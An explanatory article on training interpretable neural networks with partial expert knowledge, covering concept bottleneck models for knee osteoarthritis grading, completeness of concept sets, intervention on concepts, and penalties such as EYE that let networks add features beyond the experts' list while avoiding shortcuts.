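# Training interpretable neural networks on partial expert knowledge, in medicine and similar fields

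## Training a network on part of what experts know

A neural network can learn to diagnose disease from medical images without anyone telling it what to look for. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the network until its answers match those doctors gave on past cases, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. One remedy is to build in what doctors already know about which signs matter for a diagnosis, whether each one makes the diagnosis more or less likely, and how often each occurs. This knowledge is partial, because doctors can name many of the relevant signs but seldom all of them, and they have time to label only some of their patients' cases.

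### A knee x-ray

To assess osteoarthritis of the knee, a radiologist checks an x-ray for a narrowed space between the bones, bone spurs along their edges and a handful of other changes, then assigns a grade on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe). In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to do the same with x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Their data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit.

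The signs are concepts, which are properties that an expert can name and recognise in a case. The signs that a given model learns are its concept set, and the grade it must finally predict is the outcome. A training label is the answer that a person attaches to a case for the network to match. Here radiologists supplied labels for both the signs and the grade.

A network consists of layers, each of which uses adjustable weights to turn one list of numbers into another. For the knee, the first list holds the brightness of 512 × 512 pixels and the last holds the predicted grade. During training, a program compares the prediction with the label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. An end-to-end model learns from the grade alone, so its middle layers can represent any pattern that helps predict the grade.

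Koh and colleagues reduced one of those middle layers to ten numbers, one for each sign, and added a penalty whenever a number differed from the radiologist's reading of that sign. A small second network then computes the grade from those ten numbers alone. Such a layer is called a concept bottleneck, and on knees it did not reduce accuracy. A radiologist can read the layer and overrule it. If the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she replaces the predicted value with her own and the network recomputes the grade. This is called an intervention. Some designs add a side channel, a path by which information from the image reaches the outcome without passing through the named concepts.

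### What experts can supply

Labels on individual cases are the most direct form of expert knowledge and the most laborious to produce, because the work grows with the number of patients. Experts can also state what they know about a disease in general, which they need to do only once.

Experts can list risk factors. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, asked only for a list of variables already known to be important in medicine. When two variables carry the same information, their training method favours the one on the list, and it drops listed variables that the data do not support. Experts can also write rules. *XAI-MeD* (2026) describes each diagnostic class with simple statements, such as ones about vessel dilation or the density of exudates, joined by logical connectives such as "and" and "or".

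Experts need less precision to rank importance. For *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), a pathologist looked at 50 images of white blood cells, ten of each of five types, and rated how much each concept mattered to her classification as high, mid or low. A direction of effect is weaker still, specifying only, for example, that a higher measurement should never lower the predicted risk. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) cites work from the early 2000s in which experts preferred automatically learned rules that respected such directions, and respecting them did not make the rules perform worse.

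Finally, experts can estimate how common a sign is in each disease. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single consultation may be enough to collect these frequencies. In one of the paper's collections of skin images, the frequency of an atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of pigmented lines) among melanomas is 0.97. This frequency doesn't establish whether a particular patient has the sign, but it does rule out a neural network that finds the sign in hardly any melanomas.

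### Four gaps

Experts can leave a relevant concept off their list. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, give the example of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Most clinicians asked which features a model should use to recognise it would mention over-inflated lungs but forget the "saber sheath trachea", a windpipe squeezed flat from the sides. An earlier network had found that sign relevant without anyone's help. The sign was already in the medical literature, but a network might also pick up one that no one has described. Engineers face the same problem when they predict how long machines will last. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that the ways a complex system can degrade are never all known.

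Researchers can also drop a concept that an expert has listed. The Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded 18 signs besides the grade, and Koh and colleagues discarded eight of them, among them cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage. Each was absent from at least 95 per cent of the training x-rays, which left too few examples to learn from, and including the eight signs made the predicted grades worse.

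Some labels were also missing. Radiologists read joint space narrowing in everyone, but the Initiative had the other signs assessed only in participants who reached grade 2 or higher in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and entered zero for those signs, assuming that people who never showed arthritis did not show its signs either. The assumption is reasonable, but it meant that the signs could no longer separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers had to merge the two grades.

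Filling a gap in this way can turn a missing label into a wrong one, and labels can be wrong for other reasons. Two radiologists read each knee's grade and its joint space narrowing, and a third settled some disagreements. Only one reader judged every other sign, so we can't tell from the data how often a second reader would have disagreed. According to Nahiduzzaman and colleagues, even experts often disagree about subtle concepts. Other labels are correct but coarse. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) used a collection of lung scans in which radiologists had scored each nodule on graded scales. They turned the scores into yes-or-no concepts by cutting each scale at a threshold. A nodule with a median score of 3 or more for spiculation (spikes radiating from its edge) counts as spiculated, so one that barely reaches the threshold gets the same label as one with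 obvious spikes.

The last gap is between concept and outcome. It is narrow for the knee, because radiologists assign the grade from these same signs. The gap is wider for breast cancer, because what radiologists know is less specific. They know that a spiculated margin suggests malignancy, and BI-RADS, their standard vocabulary for describing breast images, reflects many such associations. But Ma and Gilhuijs observe that these broad associations are not calibrated to any particular patient population.

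Calibration would require accurate probabilities for each sign. The method starts by giving each sign a weight, which is the log-odds of cancer when the sign is present minus the log-odds when it is absent. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p).) If 80 per cent of lumps with the sign are malignant and 20 per cent of those without it, the weight is about 2.8. If the first figure is actually 60 per cent at a particular hospital, the weight should be about 1.8. Few radiologists could say from memory which figure is right. The calculation also treats each sign separately, so it would double-count signs that usually occur together unless something corrected for this.

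The remedy depends on the gap. Paying radiologists to label more x-rays will supply missing labels, and a second reader will catch some of the wrong ones, but neither helps with a sign that nobody thought to list.

### Letters for the knee

Much of the research on these gaps uses the same five letters. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues introduce them with the knee.

| Letter | Meaning | In the knee example |
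|---|---|---|
| X | the input | the x-ray image |
| Y | the outcome | the severity of the arthritis |
| C | the known concepts | bone spurs, joint space narrowing and the other labelled signs |
| U | the unknown concepts, which truly bear on the outcome but which the experts did not name or label | a change in the joint that is missing from the radiologists' list |
| S | a shortcut, which predicts the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere | the type of scanner |

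Suppose that patients at one hospital who have trouble walking are more likely to be x-rayed on a mobile scanner, which leaves a recognisable trace in the image. The trace then predicts severe arthritis at that hospital, and a network may well learn to use it. The prediction fails at a hospital with other scanners. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues treat C as safe from this shortcut because changing the scanner does not change whether a knee has a bone spur.

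### When a concept set is complete

A concept set is complete if, once we know the value of every concept in it, nothing else in the input would help us to predict the outcome. In symbols:

I(Y; X | C) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula means that once we know the concepts, the x-ray holds no further information about the grade. We can write the left-hand side as a difference between two uncertainties, H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C). The first is our uncertainty about the grade when we know only the concepts, and the second is our uncertainty when we also have the x-ray. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) express the same condition as conditional independence, y ⊥ x | c, in their survey *What's in the Bottle?*, and note that the design of a concept bottleneck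 implicitly assumes it.

If half the knees with the same set of readings are grade 2 and half are grade 3, the readings leave one bit of uncertainty about the grade. If a closer look at the image always settled the grade, the image would add one bit of information and the concept set would be incomplete. If a closer look never helped, the image would add no information, and the set would be complete for these knees even though the two grades remained equally likely. Completeness is therefore different from accuracy, although some definitions combine them. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, for example, counts a set as complete when it is sufficient to predict the target accurately.

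How complete a set of signs is also depends on the outcome the network predicts. Ten signs might be nearly complete for a grade that radiologists derive from those signs, but omit much of what is needed to predict the pain that a patient reports.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition in the looser form I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0 and says that it usually fails because the concepts are incomplete. Labelling many concepts on every case is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. Knab and colleagues agree, and add that completeness is difficult to assess without knowing which concepts are necessary. When the condition fails, a strict bottleneck loses useful information unless that information gets through as leakage, which is information that a learned concept carries beyond what its name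 stands for.

Mutual information does not distinguish an unknown concept from a shortcut, which accounts for much of the disagreement in this field. If we calculate it on data from the hospital with the mobile scanner, the result can be above zero even when every medical sign is already on the list, because the scanner's trace helps predict the grade. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, instead use a causal notion of completeness, assuming that C and U together contain everything that causally influences Y. But they concede that a network searching the image for U will return a mixture of U and S. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues assume that the scanner adds no information once the concepts are known, and they acknowledge that no one can test this without knowing what the shortcut is. Anyone who lets a network look beyond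 the experts' list therefore needs a way to stop it from using the scanner's trace.

### From expert systems to concept bottlenecks

Attempts to put doctors' knowledge into machines long predate deep learning. In the 1970s MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics using several hundred if–then rules that its developers had drawn from specialists. Such expert systems could use only what someone had written down. In 2009 two groups of researchers instead trained computers to detect attributes that people had named. Kumar and colleagues used this method to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues used it to identify animals, including kinds that did not appear in the training pictures. End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than both systems, and Koh and colleagues say this led to the common belief that a model must give up accuracy to use human concepts. Researchers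 returned to concepts around 2018, at first in systems for single tasks such as diagnosing retinal disease. In 2020 Koh and colleagues described a way to turn any end-to-end network into a concept bottleneck model. The literature has grown quickly since. Of the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025, and more than 80 per cent deal only with images.

### Five views

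Researchers now hold five views on what to do with incomplete expert knowledge.

- Predict only through the named concepts, so that a doctor can check and overrule everything on which the outcome rests.
- Keep the named concepts but let the network add to them, since the experts' list is bound to have gaps.
- Use what experts know to constrain training, for example by penalising weight on features that no expert has marked as relevant.
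- Teach the concepts without an expert label on every case, and draw on sign frequencies or on models that match images with text.
- Train end-to-end, without concepts, and check afterwards what the network has learned.

The choice among them depends largely on questions of fact. A strict bottleneck loses little accuracy if the experts' concepts cover nearly everything needed to predict the outcome, and how much they cover will differ between medical fields. A bottleneck is also useful only if the number marked "bone spur" actually tracks bone spurs and the labels used to train it were reliable. Named concepts may protect a model when it moves to a hospital with different scanners and patients, or the concept predictions may fail there along with the rest of the model. The whole approach also assumes that clinicians who can see and correct a model's concepts make better decisions than clinicians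 who see only its answer.

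## The case for predicting only through named concepts

Supporters of strict concept bottlenecks want doctors to be able to question a neural network's prediction as they would a colleague's. When two radiologists disagree about the grade of a knee, one can ask the other which signs led to it. If the other cites a bone spur that looks to the first like a shadow, they can check that spot again and may change the grade. Because the network predicts the grade only from the listed signs, a doctor can see which signs led to a prediction, ask how the grade would change if one sign were different, and correct a sign that the network has misread.

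### Interpretable by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the general argument for models of this kind. She thinks people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand from the start, instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or one whose owner keeps it secret.

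Her main objection to such explanations is that some of them must be wrong. An explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If it did so perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and users can't tell which those are. Even when the two models agree, they may have used different information. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network, but they don't show what the network detected there. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps for a single photograph of a dog, one explaining the answer "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". Similarly, a radiologist couldn't tell from a bright patch at the edge of a knee joint whether the network had detected a bone spur there.

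She also points out that people often have to combine a prediction with information the model never received. A doctor who has examined the patient needs to know what the predicted grade is already based on before deciding how far to adjust it.

Rudin rejects the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data that come as meaningful measurements such as age or number of past strokes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team much more, because it let them find errors in the data. She suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well.

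Rudin's argument is harder to make for X-rays, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains that the argument is strong when outcomes are noisy, so that people with identical records can have different futures. Many different models then predict about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple. This reasoning does not apply to tasks with almost no noise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a chair, and she grants that enormously complex networks dominate computer vision.

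In a concept bottleneck model, a complex network first detects signs such as bone spurs in the x-ray, and a much smaller network then turns those signs into a grade. Nobody can follow the first step in detail, but a radiologist can check its result by looking at the x-ray.

### How the model works

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where x is the input, such as the 262,144 pixel values of a knee x-ray. The function g predicts k concepts from the input, ĉ = g(x), and the function f predicts the outcome from those predicted concepts, ŷ = f(ĉ). Because f receives only ĉ, two x-rays with the same ten predicted signs always get the same grade, however different the images look.

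For knee x-rays, g is a standard image-recognition network pretrained on everyday photographs, and the researchers retrained most of it on the x-rays. Their f is a small three-layer network.

Training needs a measure of error for the outcome, L_Y, and one for each concept, L_Cj, where j indexes the concepts. For knees, each is the squared difference between prediction and label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine these errors. In the formulas below, i indexes the training cases.

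**Independent training** fits the two functions separately:

f minimises Σ_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)

g minimises Σ_i Σ_j L_Cj(g_j(x_i), c_ij)

Here f learns from the radiologists' own readings, and it first meets predicted signs when someone uses the finished model.

**Sequential training** fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and fits f to its predictions:

f minimises Σ_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)

This lets f compensate for consistent mistakes in g. If g tends to score small bone spurs too low, f can learn to give a low score more weight.

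**Joint training** fits both functions at once:

f and g minimise Σ_i [L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_j L_Cj(g_j(x_i), c_ij)]

The weight λ sets how much a misread sign counts compared with a wrong grade. Suppose the predicted grade is off by 0.5, one sign is off by 0.4 and the other signs are exact. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0.16. With λ = 1 the total is 0.41, and the misread sign accounts for more than a third of it. With λ = 0.01 the total is 0.2516, and the sign accounts for less than 1 per cent, so training will do little to correct it. Joint training becomes equivalent to end-to-end training as λ approaches zero, and to sequential training as λ grows very large. Koh and colleagues looked for the value that gave the most accurate outcomes while keeping the concepts accurate, and chose 1 for knees and 0.01 for a second task, identifying birds.

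### Accuracy on knees and birds

Of the 36,369 knee observations, the researchers used 21,340 for training and 11,320, from other patients, for testing. They merged the two lowest grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3, and measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual grades.

The bird data contained 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The error for birds is the share of photographs for which the model predicted the wrong species.

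| Model | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| No bottleneck, but trained to predict the concepts as well | 0.425 | 0.162 |

On knee x-rays, the two best bottleneck models made errors about 5 per cent smaller than the end-to-end model's. The saving in x-rays was more striking. With about a quarter of them, the sequential model matched an end-to-end model trained on the full set, though it needed more labels. A quarter of the training set is about 5,300 x-rays, each labelled with ten signs and a grade, which makes almost 59,000 values, compared with 21,340 grades for the end-to-end model. Koh and colleagues think this can still be a good exchange in medicine, because a new case may require an invasive or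 expensive procedure, whereas a doctor who is already looking at an image can note a few more signs with fairly little extra effort.

The model in the last row of the table learned to predict the signs as a side task, and it achieved most of the improvement on knees without basing its grade on them. This suggests that the concept labels helped more than the bottleneck did. But a doctor can't correct this model, because changing one of its predicted signs has no effect on its grade.

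The bottleneck models were less accurate than the end-to-end model on birds. The end-to-end model got 17.5 per cent of species wrong, the joint bottleneck model 19.9 per cent, and the independent and sequential bottleneck models about 24 per cent. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite Koh and colleagues' work among methods that make networks interpretable without sacrificing accuracy, which is true for the knees but overstates the results for the birds. The independent and sequential models misjudged only 3.4 per cent of the attributes, but with 112 attributes that is nearly four mistakes per photograph, possibly enough to confuse two similar species. Joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the concepts shift in whatever way helped to identify the species, but this can also let them carry information unrelated to their names. However,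 the bottleneck models made fewer errors than the end-to-end model when the researchers changed the backgrounds behind the birds.

### Correcting a concept

When a doctor intervenes on a concept, the computer only has to rerun f on the edited list, with no retraining. She can also enter a value she doesn't believe, to find out whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if the joint space were normal. Either edit changes only a number inside the model. If swelling goes along with arthritis, correcting the predicted swelling can improve the predicted grade, even though treating the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

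Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the labels in their dataset. They used separate x-rays to rank the ten signs by how much correcting each one improved the grade, then corrected the signs in that order on every test x-ray. Correcting two signs cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a far larger improvement than any of the training schemes had produced. The researchers suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that only careful studies with people could establish this.

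How well corrections work depends on how the model was trained. When the researchers replaced the predicted values of all ten signs with radiologists' readings, the independently trained model had the lowest error, because its f, which predicts from the signs, had been trained on such readings. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other models.

With joint training, correcting the concepts can fail to improve the prediction. Koh and colleagues trained a knee model with a small penalty for concept errors (λ = 0.01), and replacing its predicted clinical signs with the true ones slightly increased the error. The penalty was too weak to keep the values in the bottleneck on the same scale as the labels, so a radiologist's reading did not match the values the rest of the model had been trained to use.

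The bird models show a similar conflict. For yes-or-no concepts, the sequential and joint versions of g pass on a raw score that can take any value, so it isn't obvious what number should stand for a corrected "yes". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores. These corrections did not improve the joint model, which was the most accurate of the three bottlenecks. Corrections worked when the researchers rebuilt the joint model to pass on probabilities, but its error without corrections rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

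Making a model easier to read may also make corrections less useful. Rudin and colleagues complain that the step from concepts to outcome often remains a black box even when the concepts are clear. The three-layer f in the knee model is open to this complaint. A linear f, which multiplies each sign by a fixed weight and adds up the results, would avoid the problem because a doctor could read the weights. But when Koh and colleagues tried a linear f on knees, corrections helped less than with the three-layer f, although the two had been about as accurate before corrections, and they could not explain why.

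### Reading concepts from an ordinary network

Koh and colleagues found that bottleneck models predicted concepts more accurately than probes applied to a network trained end-to-end. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a concept from the numbers in one of the network's middle layers. On the knee task, the average error for a sign was 0.68 with the best linear probes and 0.53 with the bottleneck models, on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. On birds, the probes got 9 per cent of attributes wrong and the bottleneck models 3 per cent. A probe can recover only what the network has kept, and a network trained on grades alone may not keep a spur on the inner side of the knee separate from one on the outer side.

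Koh and colleagues also objected that even when a probe reads a concept accurately, it doesn't show how to change the network's numbers so that this concept alone changes, so a doctor can't intervene. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) found a way to intervene using probes in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train a probe on a small set of cases with concept labels. When a user corrects the concepts, a program searches for new middle-layer numbers that stay close to the original ones but from which the probe reads the corrected values. The rest of the network then computes a new outcome from these new numbers. On chest x-rays, ordinary networks that they had fine-tuned for such edits responded to corrections better than concept bottleneck models did.

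The ability to correct concepts is therefore no longer a reason in itself to choose a strict bottleneck. A better reason is that a strict bottleneck is meant to predict from the listed concepts alone. When a network is edited through a probe, its prediction can still depend on information that the probe does not read, so a doctor who has checked every concept may not have checked everything that affects the prediction. A strict bottleneck avoids this problem as long as its concepts carry no hidden information of their own.

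### Why concepts can save data

Koh and colleagues also worked out, for a simple case, when a bottleneck should learn from fewer examples. They replaced both networks with linear regressions. The input X consists of d numbers, and the k concepts and the outcome follow from it like this:

C = XB + noise with variance σ_C²

Y = Cb + noise with variance σ_Y²

The models must estimate the weights B and b. Estimates from limited data are never exact, which adds to a model's error. A model's excess error is its average squared error minus that of the best possible prediction from X.

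An end-to-end regression estimates d weights directly from the outcome, which contains both sources of noise. With n training cases, where n is large, its excess error is about d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n. An independently trained bottleneck first learns to predict the concepts from the input. This also involves the d inputs but only the concept noise, and it contributes about dσ_C²/n. The bottleneck then estimates k weights from concepts to outcome, which contributes at most about kσ_Y²/n. Dividing the bottleneck's total by that of the end-to-end model gives the bound:

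relative excess error ≤ (kσ_Y²/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Suppose there is one concept for every hundred inputs, so k/d = 0.01, and the outcome is ten times noisier than the concepts, with σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1. The bound is (0.01 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the end-to-end model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the outcome, with σ_C² = 1, the bound rises to about 0.5. In this example, using fewer concepts would make little difference, because nearly all the remaining error comes from noise in the concepts.

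The setting favors the bottleneck. Every relationship is linear, the inputs and noise follow normal distributions, and no two concepts overlap in what they measure. Each half of the bottleneck gets its own n training cases, while the end-to-end model gets only n in total. Most importantly, the setting assumes that the concept set is complete, meaning that the input affects the outcome only through the concepts.

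Without that last assumption, the bottleneck can lose its advantage as data grows. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and ten concepts, with the same noise as before, and the experts missed a concept whose absence adds 0.05 to the bottleneck's squared error. With 10,000 training cases, the end-to-end model has an excess error of about 0.12, and the bottleneck has about 0.06, including the 0.05 from the missing concept. With 100,000 cases, the end-to-end model has about 0.01 and the bottleneck still has about 0.05, because more data cannot supply the missing concept. This suggests that strict bottlenecks are most attractive where patients are few, which fits the data saving on knees.

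The strict design can do worse in theory, even in linear models. Hayashi and Sawada (2024), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, analysed three-layer linear networks and found that the error was lower when the experts' concepts made up only part of the middle layer rather than all of it.

### A favourable test

The main objection to the knee study is that radiologists assess the grade from the same signs the model learned. *U2-BENCH* (2025), a set of tests for AI models that interpret ultrasound images, describes the scale. Grade 2 means definite bone spurs and possibly a narrowed joint space. Grade 4 means large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis (hardening of the bone next to the joint) and definite deformity. Koh and colleagues' ten concepts were four readings of spurs, four of sclerosis and two of narrowing. These covered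 almost everything in the definition, so it is hardly surprising that predicting the grade only through them did no harm. The results of the corrections are hardly surprising either, because the corrections gave the model the kind of readings that radiologists use to work out the grade.

Merging grades 0 and 1 made the test even easier, because it removed the one distinction for which the labelled concepts were clearly incomplete. People also find this distinction hard. *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026) notes that readers vary most in the early grades, where the changes are subtle and can resemble normal anatomy.

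*Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that did less well on x-rays from the same source. The system measured narrowing, spurs and sclerosis automatically and kept all five grades. A model that used only these measurements assigned the right grade to 54 per cent of knees. A second model, which also received features taken directly from the image, graded 66 per cent correctly. On a measure of agreement that penalises large mistakes more heavily, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the two models scored 0.63 and 0.84.

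That is a large loss for a task defined by these signs, but the choice of signs probably didn't cause it. Irfan and colleagues had expert labels for the signs on only 400 to 500 images, and some of the measurements were poor. Agreement with the experts on bone spurs averaged 0.38 on the same kind of scale and was 0.10 at one of the four sites. In a strict bottleneck, such mistakes directly affect the grade. The knee study therefore had a second advantage, because Koh and colleagues had a value for every sign on more than 21,000 training x-rays.

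Their result is still useful. They expect bottlenecks to suit medicine because doctors often define a diagnosis by a standard list of signs, and the knee is a fair example of such a diagnosis. The result is much weaker evidence about outcomes that nobody defines by a list, such as whether a patient will die in hospital.

### Strict bottlenecks in 2026

In their survey of more than 100 papers, Knab and colleagues still count explanation and correction as the main strengths of concept bottlenecks, along with easier debugging. When a prediction is wrong, developers can check whether the model got a concept wrong or drew the wrong conclusion from correct concepts. But Knab and colleagues disagree with Rudin on accuracy, describing a persistent trade-off with interpretability. Early bottleneck models matched or beat black boxes when experts had labelled every concept on every case. According to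 Knab and colleagues, such labels are rarely available in practice, and models perform worse when the concepts omit something the task requires. Many researchers have since used pretrained models to label concepts, and some let information bypass the concepts.

No training scheme has proved best either. Knab and colleagues warn that joint training can cause leakage. After sequential training, corrections can have unexpected effects because users don't know what values the model normally produces. To limit leakage and make corrections work, they usually recommend independent training, but it may require concept labels for both halves of the model. They also found few studies with real users, and those often tested whether the concept names made sense to people rather than whether the explanations helped them make decisions or find faults in the model.

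## The case for letting the network add what experts left out

A strict bottleneck cannot use a sign that is missing from its list of concepts, however clearly the sign shows in the image. One response is to keep the experts' concepts and let the network find further signs itself. Supporters of this approach hope to regain the accuracy lost to an incomplete list, while still basing much of the prediction on concepts a doctor can read. However, the network may learn traces left by the scanner instead of medical signs.

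### A sign that few clinicians would list

Wang, Jabbour and colleagues use the example of the saber sheath trachea to argue that a network should be able to add to the experts' list. This flattened windpipe is a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) that most clinicians would leave off their list. Some of these researchers had earlier trained a network on chest x-rays and health records to identify the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous loss of lung function. One possible cause is a COPD flare-up, and the network learned to use the shape of the windpipe to identify it. A strict bottleneck built from the clinicians' list would have left that sign out.

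Doctors identify the cause of acute respiratory failure correctly only about 70 per cent of the time, according to the studies that Wang, Jabbour and colleagues cite. Networks have done better, including at other hospitals, and the researchers take this as a hint that networks use features that people do not. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a network could also do better by weighing the familiar signs more consistently. Letting the network add features also has a practical advantage, because even when doctors know every relevant sign, there may be too many to label.

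### Two ways to add to the concepts

Wang, Jabbour and colleagues propose two designs, which they call concept credible models. Each adds a prediction from the known concepts to a prediction from the whole image.

The residual version works in two stages. The researchers first train a strict bottleneck, f_CBM, and then train a second network, f_x, to predict whatever the bottleneck got wrong:

f_RES(x) = f_CBM(x) + f_x(x)

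The model therefore uses the known concepts first to explain the outcome. If they explain nearly all of it, the second network has little left to learn.

The other version fits everything at once. It takes the known concepts, f_c(x), and the features in the last layer of an ordinary end-to-end network, f_x(x), and gives each a weight:

f_EYE(x) = θ_c · f_c(x) + θ_x · f_x(x)

Training minimises the prediction error plus λJ, where λ sets the strength of a penalty J on the weights:

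J = ‖θ_x‖₁ + √(‖θ_x‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²)

Here ‖θ_x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights on the unnamed features, and ‖θ_c‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights on the known concepts. Wang, Oh and colleagues invented this penalty for linear models and named it EYE, for "expert yielded estimates".

The penalty favours known concepts because weight on an unnamed feature counts twice, once by itself and once under the root. Suppose a bone spur and a scanner trace carry exactly the same information, so their two weights only need to add up to 1. The penalty is 1 if all the weight is on the spur and 2 if it is all on the scanner trace. Squaring the weights of known concepts also favours keeping several that overlap. Two interchangeable ones with a weight of 0.5 each give a penalty of about 0.71, which is less than using either alone. For unnamed features, the absolute values instead push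 the weights of redundant ones to exactly zero.

A simpler penalty would add a multiple of the squared weights of known features to a multiple of the absolute weights of unknown ones, but Wang, Oh and colleagues found that the feature it favors can change with the size of the weights. If the penalty is half the square of a known feature's weight plus the absolute value of an unknown feature's weight, putting a total weight of 1 on the known feature gives a penalty of 0.5, compared with 1 for the unknown feature. With a total weight of 4, the penalties are 8 and 4, so the penalty now favors the unknown feature. With EYE, doubling every weight doubles the penalty, so the favored feature stays the same at any size.

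The preference is also mild. In the example of the spur and the scanner trace, moving a tenth of the weight to the trace raises the penalty only from 1 to about 1.006. This is enough to decide between features that predict equally well, but the model can still use a feature that carries information of its own. To set λ, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues take the largest value that keeps accuracy on held-out data statistically no worse than an end-to-end model's.

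Wang, Oh and colleagues first tried the penalty on hospital records, where the experts' list was badly incomplete. They used 143,602 admissions to one American hospital to predict which patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals. Of the 4,739 yes-or-no variables in the records, 264 matched risk factors that specialists had picked from the medical literature. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen infected patient above an uninfected one, so guessing scores 0.5. A model restricted to the 264 risk factors scored 0.598. The EYE model, which could use every variable, scored 0.753, close to the 0.768 of the best model they tried. The known risk factors also ranked much higher among its most heavily weighted variables than in any other model that used the full records. When the researchers shuffled the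 experts' list so that it marked arbitrary variables as risk factors, the AUC fell only to 0.748.

The gap between 0.598 and 0.753 is strong evidence that the list left out useful information. It doesn't prove that all of this information was medical, because the test patients came from a later year at the same hospital, where a shortcut specific to that hospital could still have worked.

### A worked example

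Wang, Jabbour and colleagues illustrate the problem using a regression on a known concept C, an unknown concept U and a shortcut S. The true outcome is Y = C + U. In the training data, S always equals C, as if every patient with a bone spur had been to the mobile scanner and nobody else had. For simplicity, let all three variables average zero, and let U be unrelated to C and S.

Because S and C are identical in training, the formula (1 − t)C + tS + U fits the training data perfectly for any value of t. Ordinary software often breaks such ties by choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is (1 − t)² + t² + 1, which is smallest at t = 0.5. A patient at another hospital might have C = 1, S = 0 and U = 1, with a true outcome of 2.

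| Method | Formula learned | Score for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.5C + 0.5S + U | 1.5 |
| Strict bottleneck | C | 1 |
| Known concepts first, then residual | C + U | 2 |
| EYE penalty | C + U | 2 |

The strict bottleneck does worst for this patient because it has no access to U; its error is unrelated to the scanner. The residual version starts with the same formula, C, and only U remains to be explained. The shortcut doesn't help predict U, so it gets no weight.

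Training the EYE version selects the formula with the lowest penalty among those that fit. If we ignore the slight shrinking of weights that any penalty causes, each formula's penalty is (1 + t) + √((1 + t)² + (1 − t)²), which is 2.41 at t = 0, 3.08 at t = 0.5 and 4 at t = 1. The penalty is lowest at t = 0, so the model leaves S out.

The residual version fails when the unknown concept correlates with the shortcut. Suppose that all three numbers have a variance of 1 and that U has a correlation of 0.5 with C, and therefore with S as well. The first stage uses only C, so its weight on C includes part of U's effect, and it learns 1.5C. That leaves U − 0.5C for the second stage. Since S and C are identical in training, the second stage can subtract the excess 0.5C through either one, and choosing the smallest weights splits it evenly between them. The final formula is 1.25C − 0.25S + U, which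 gives our patient a score of 2.25. The EYE version fits all the weights together, so it avoids this error and still arrives at C + U.

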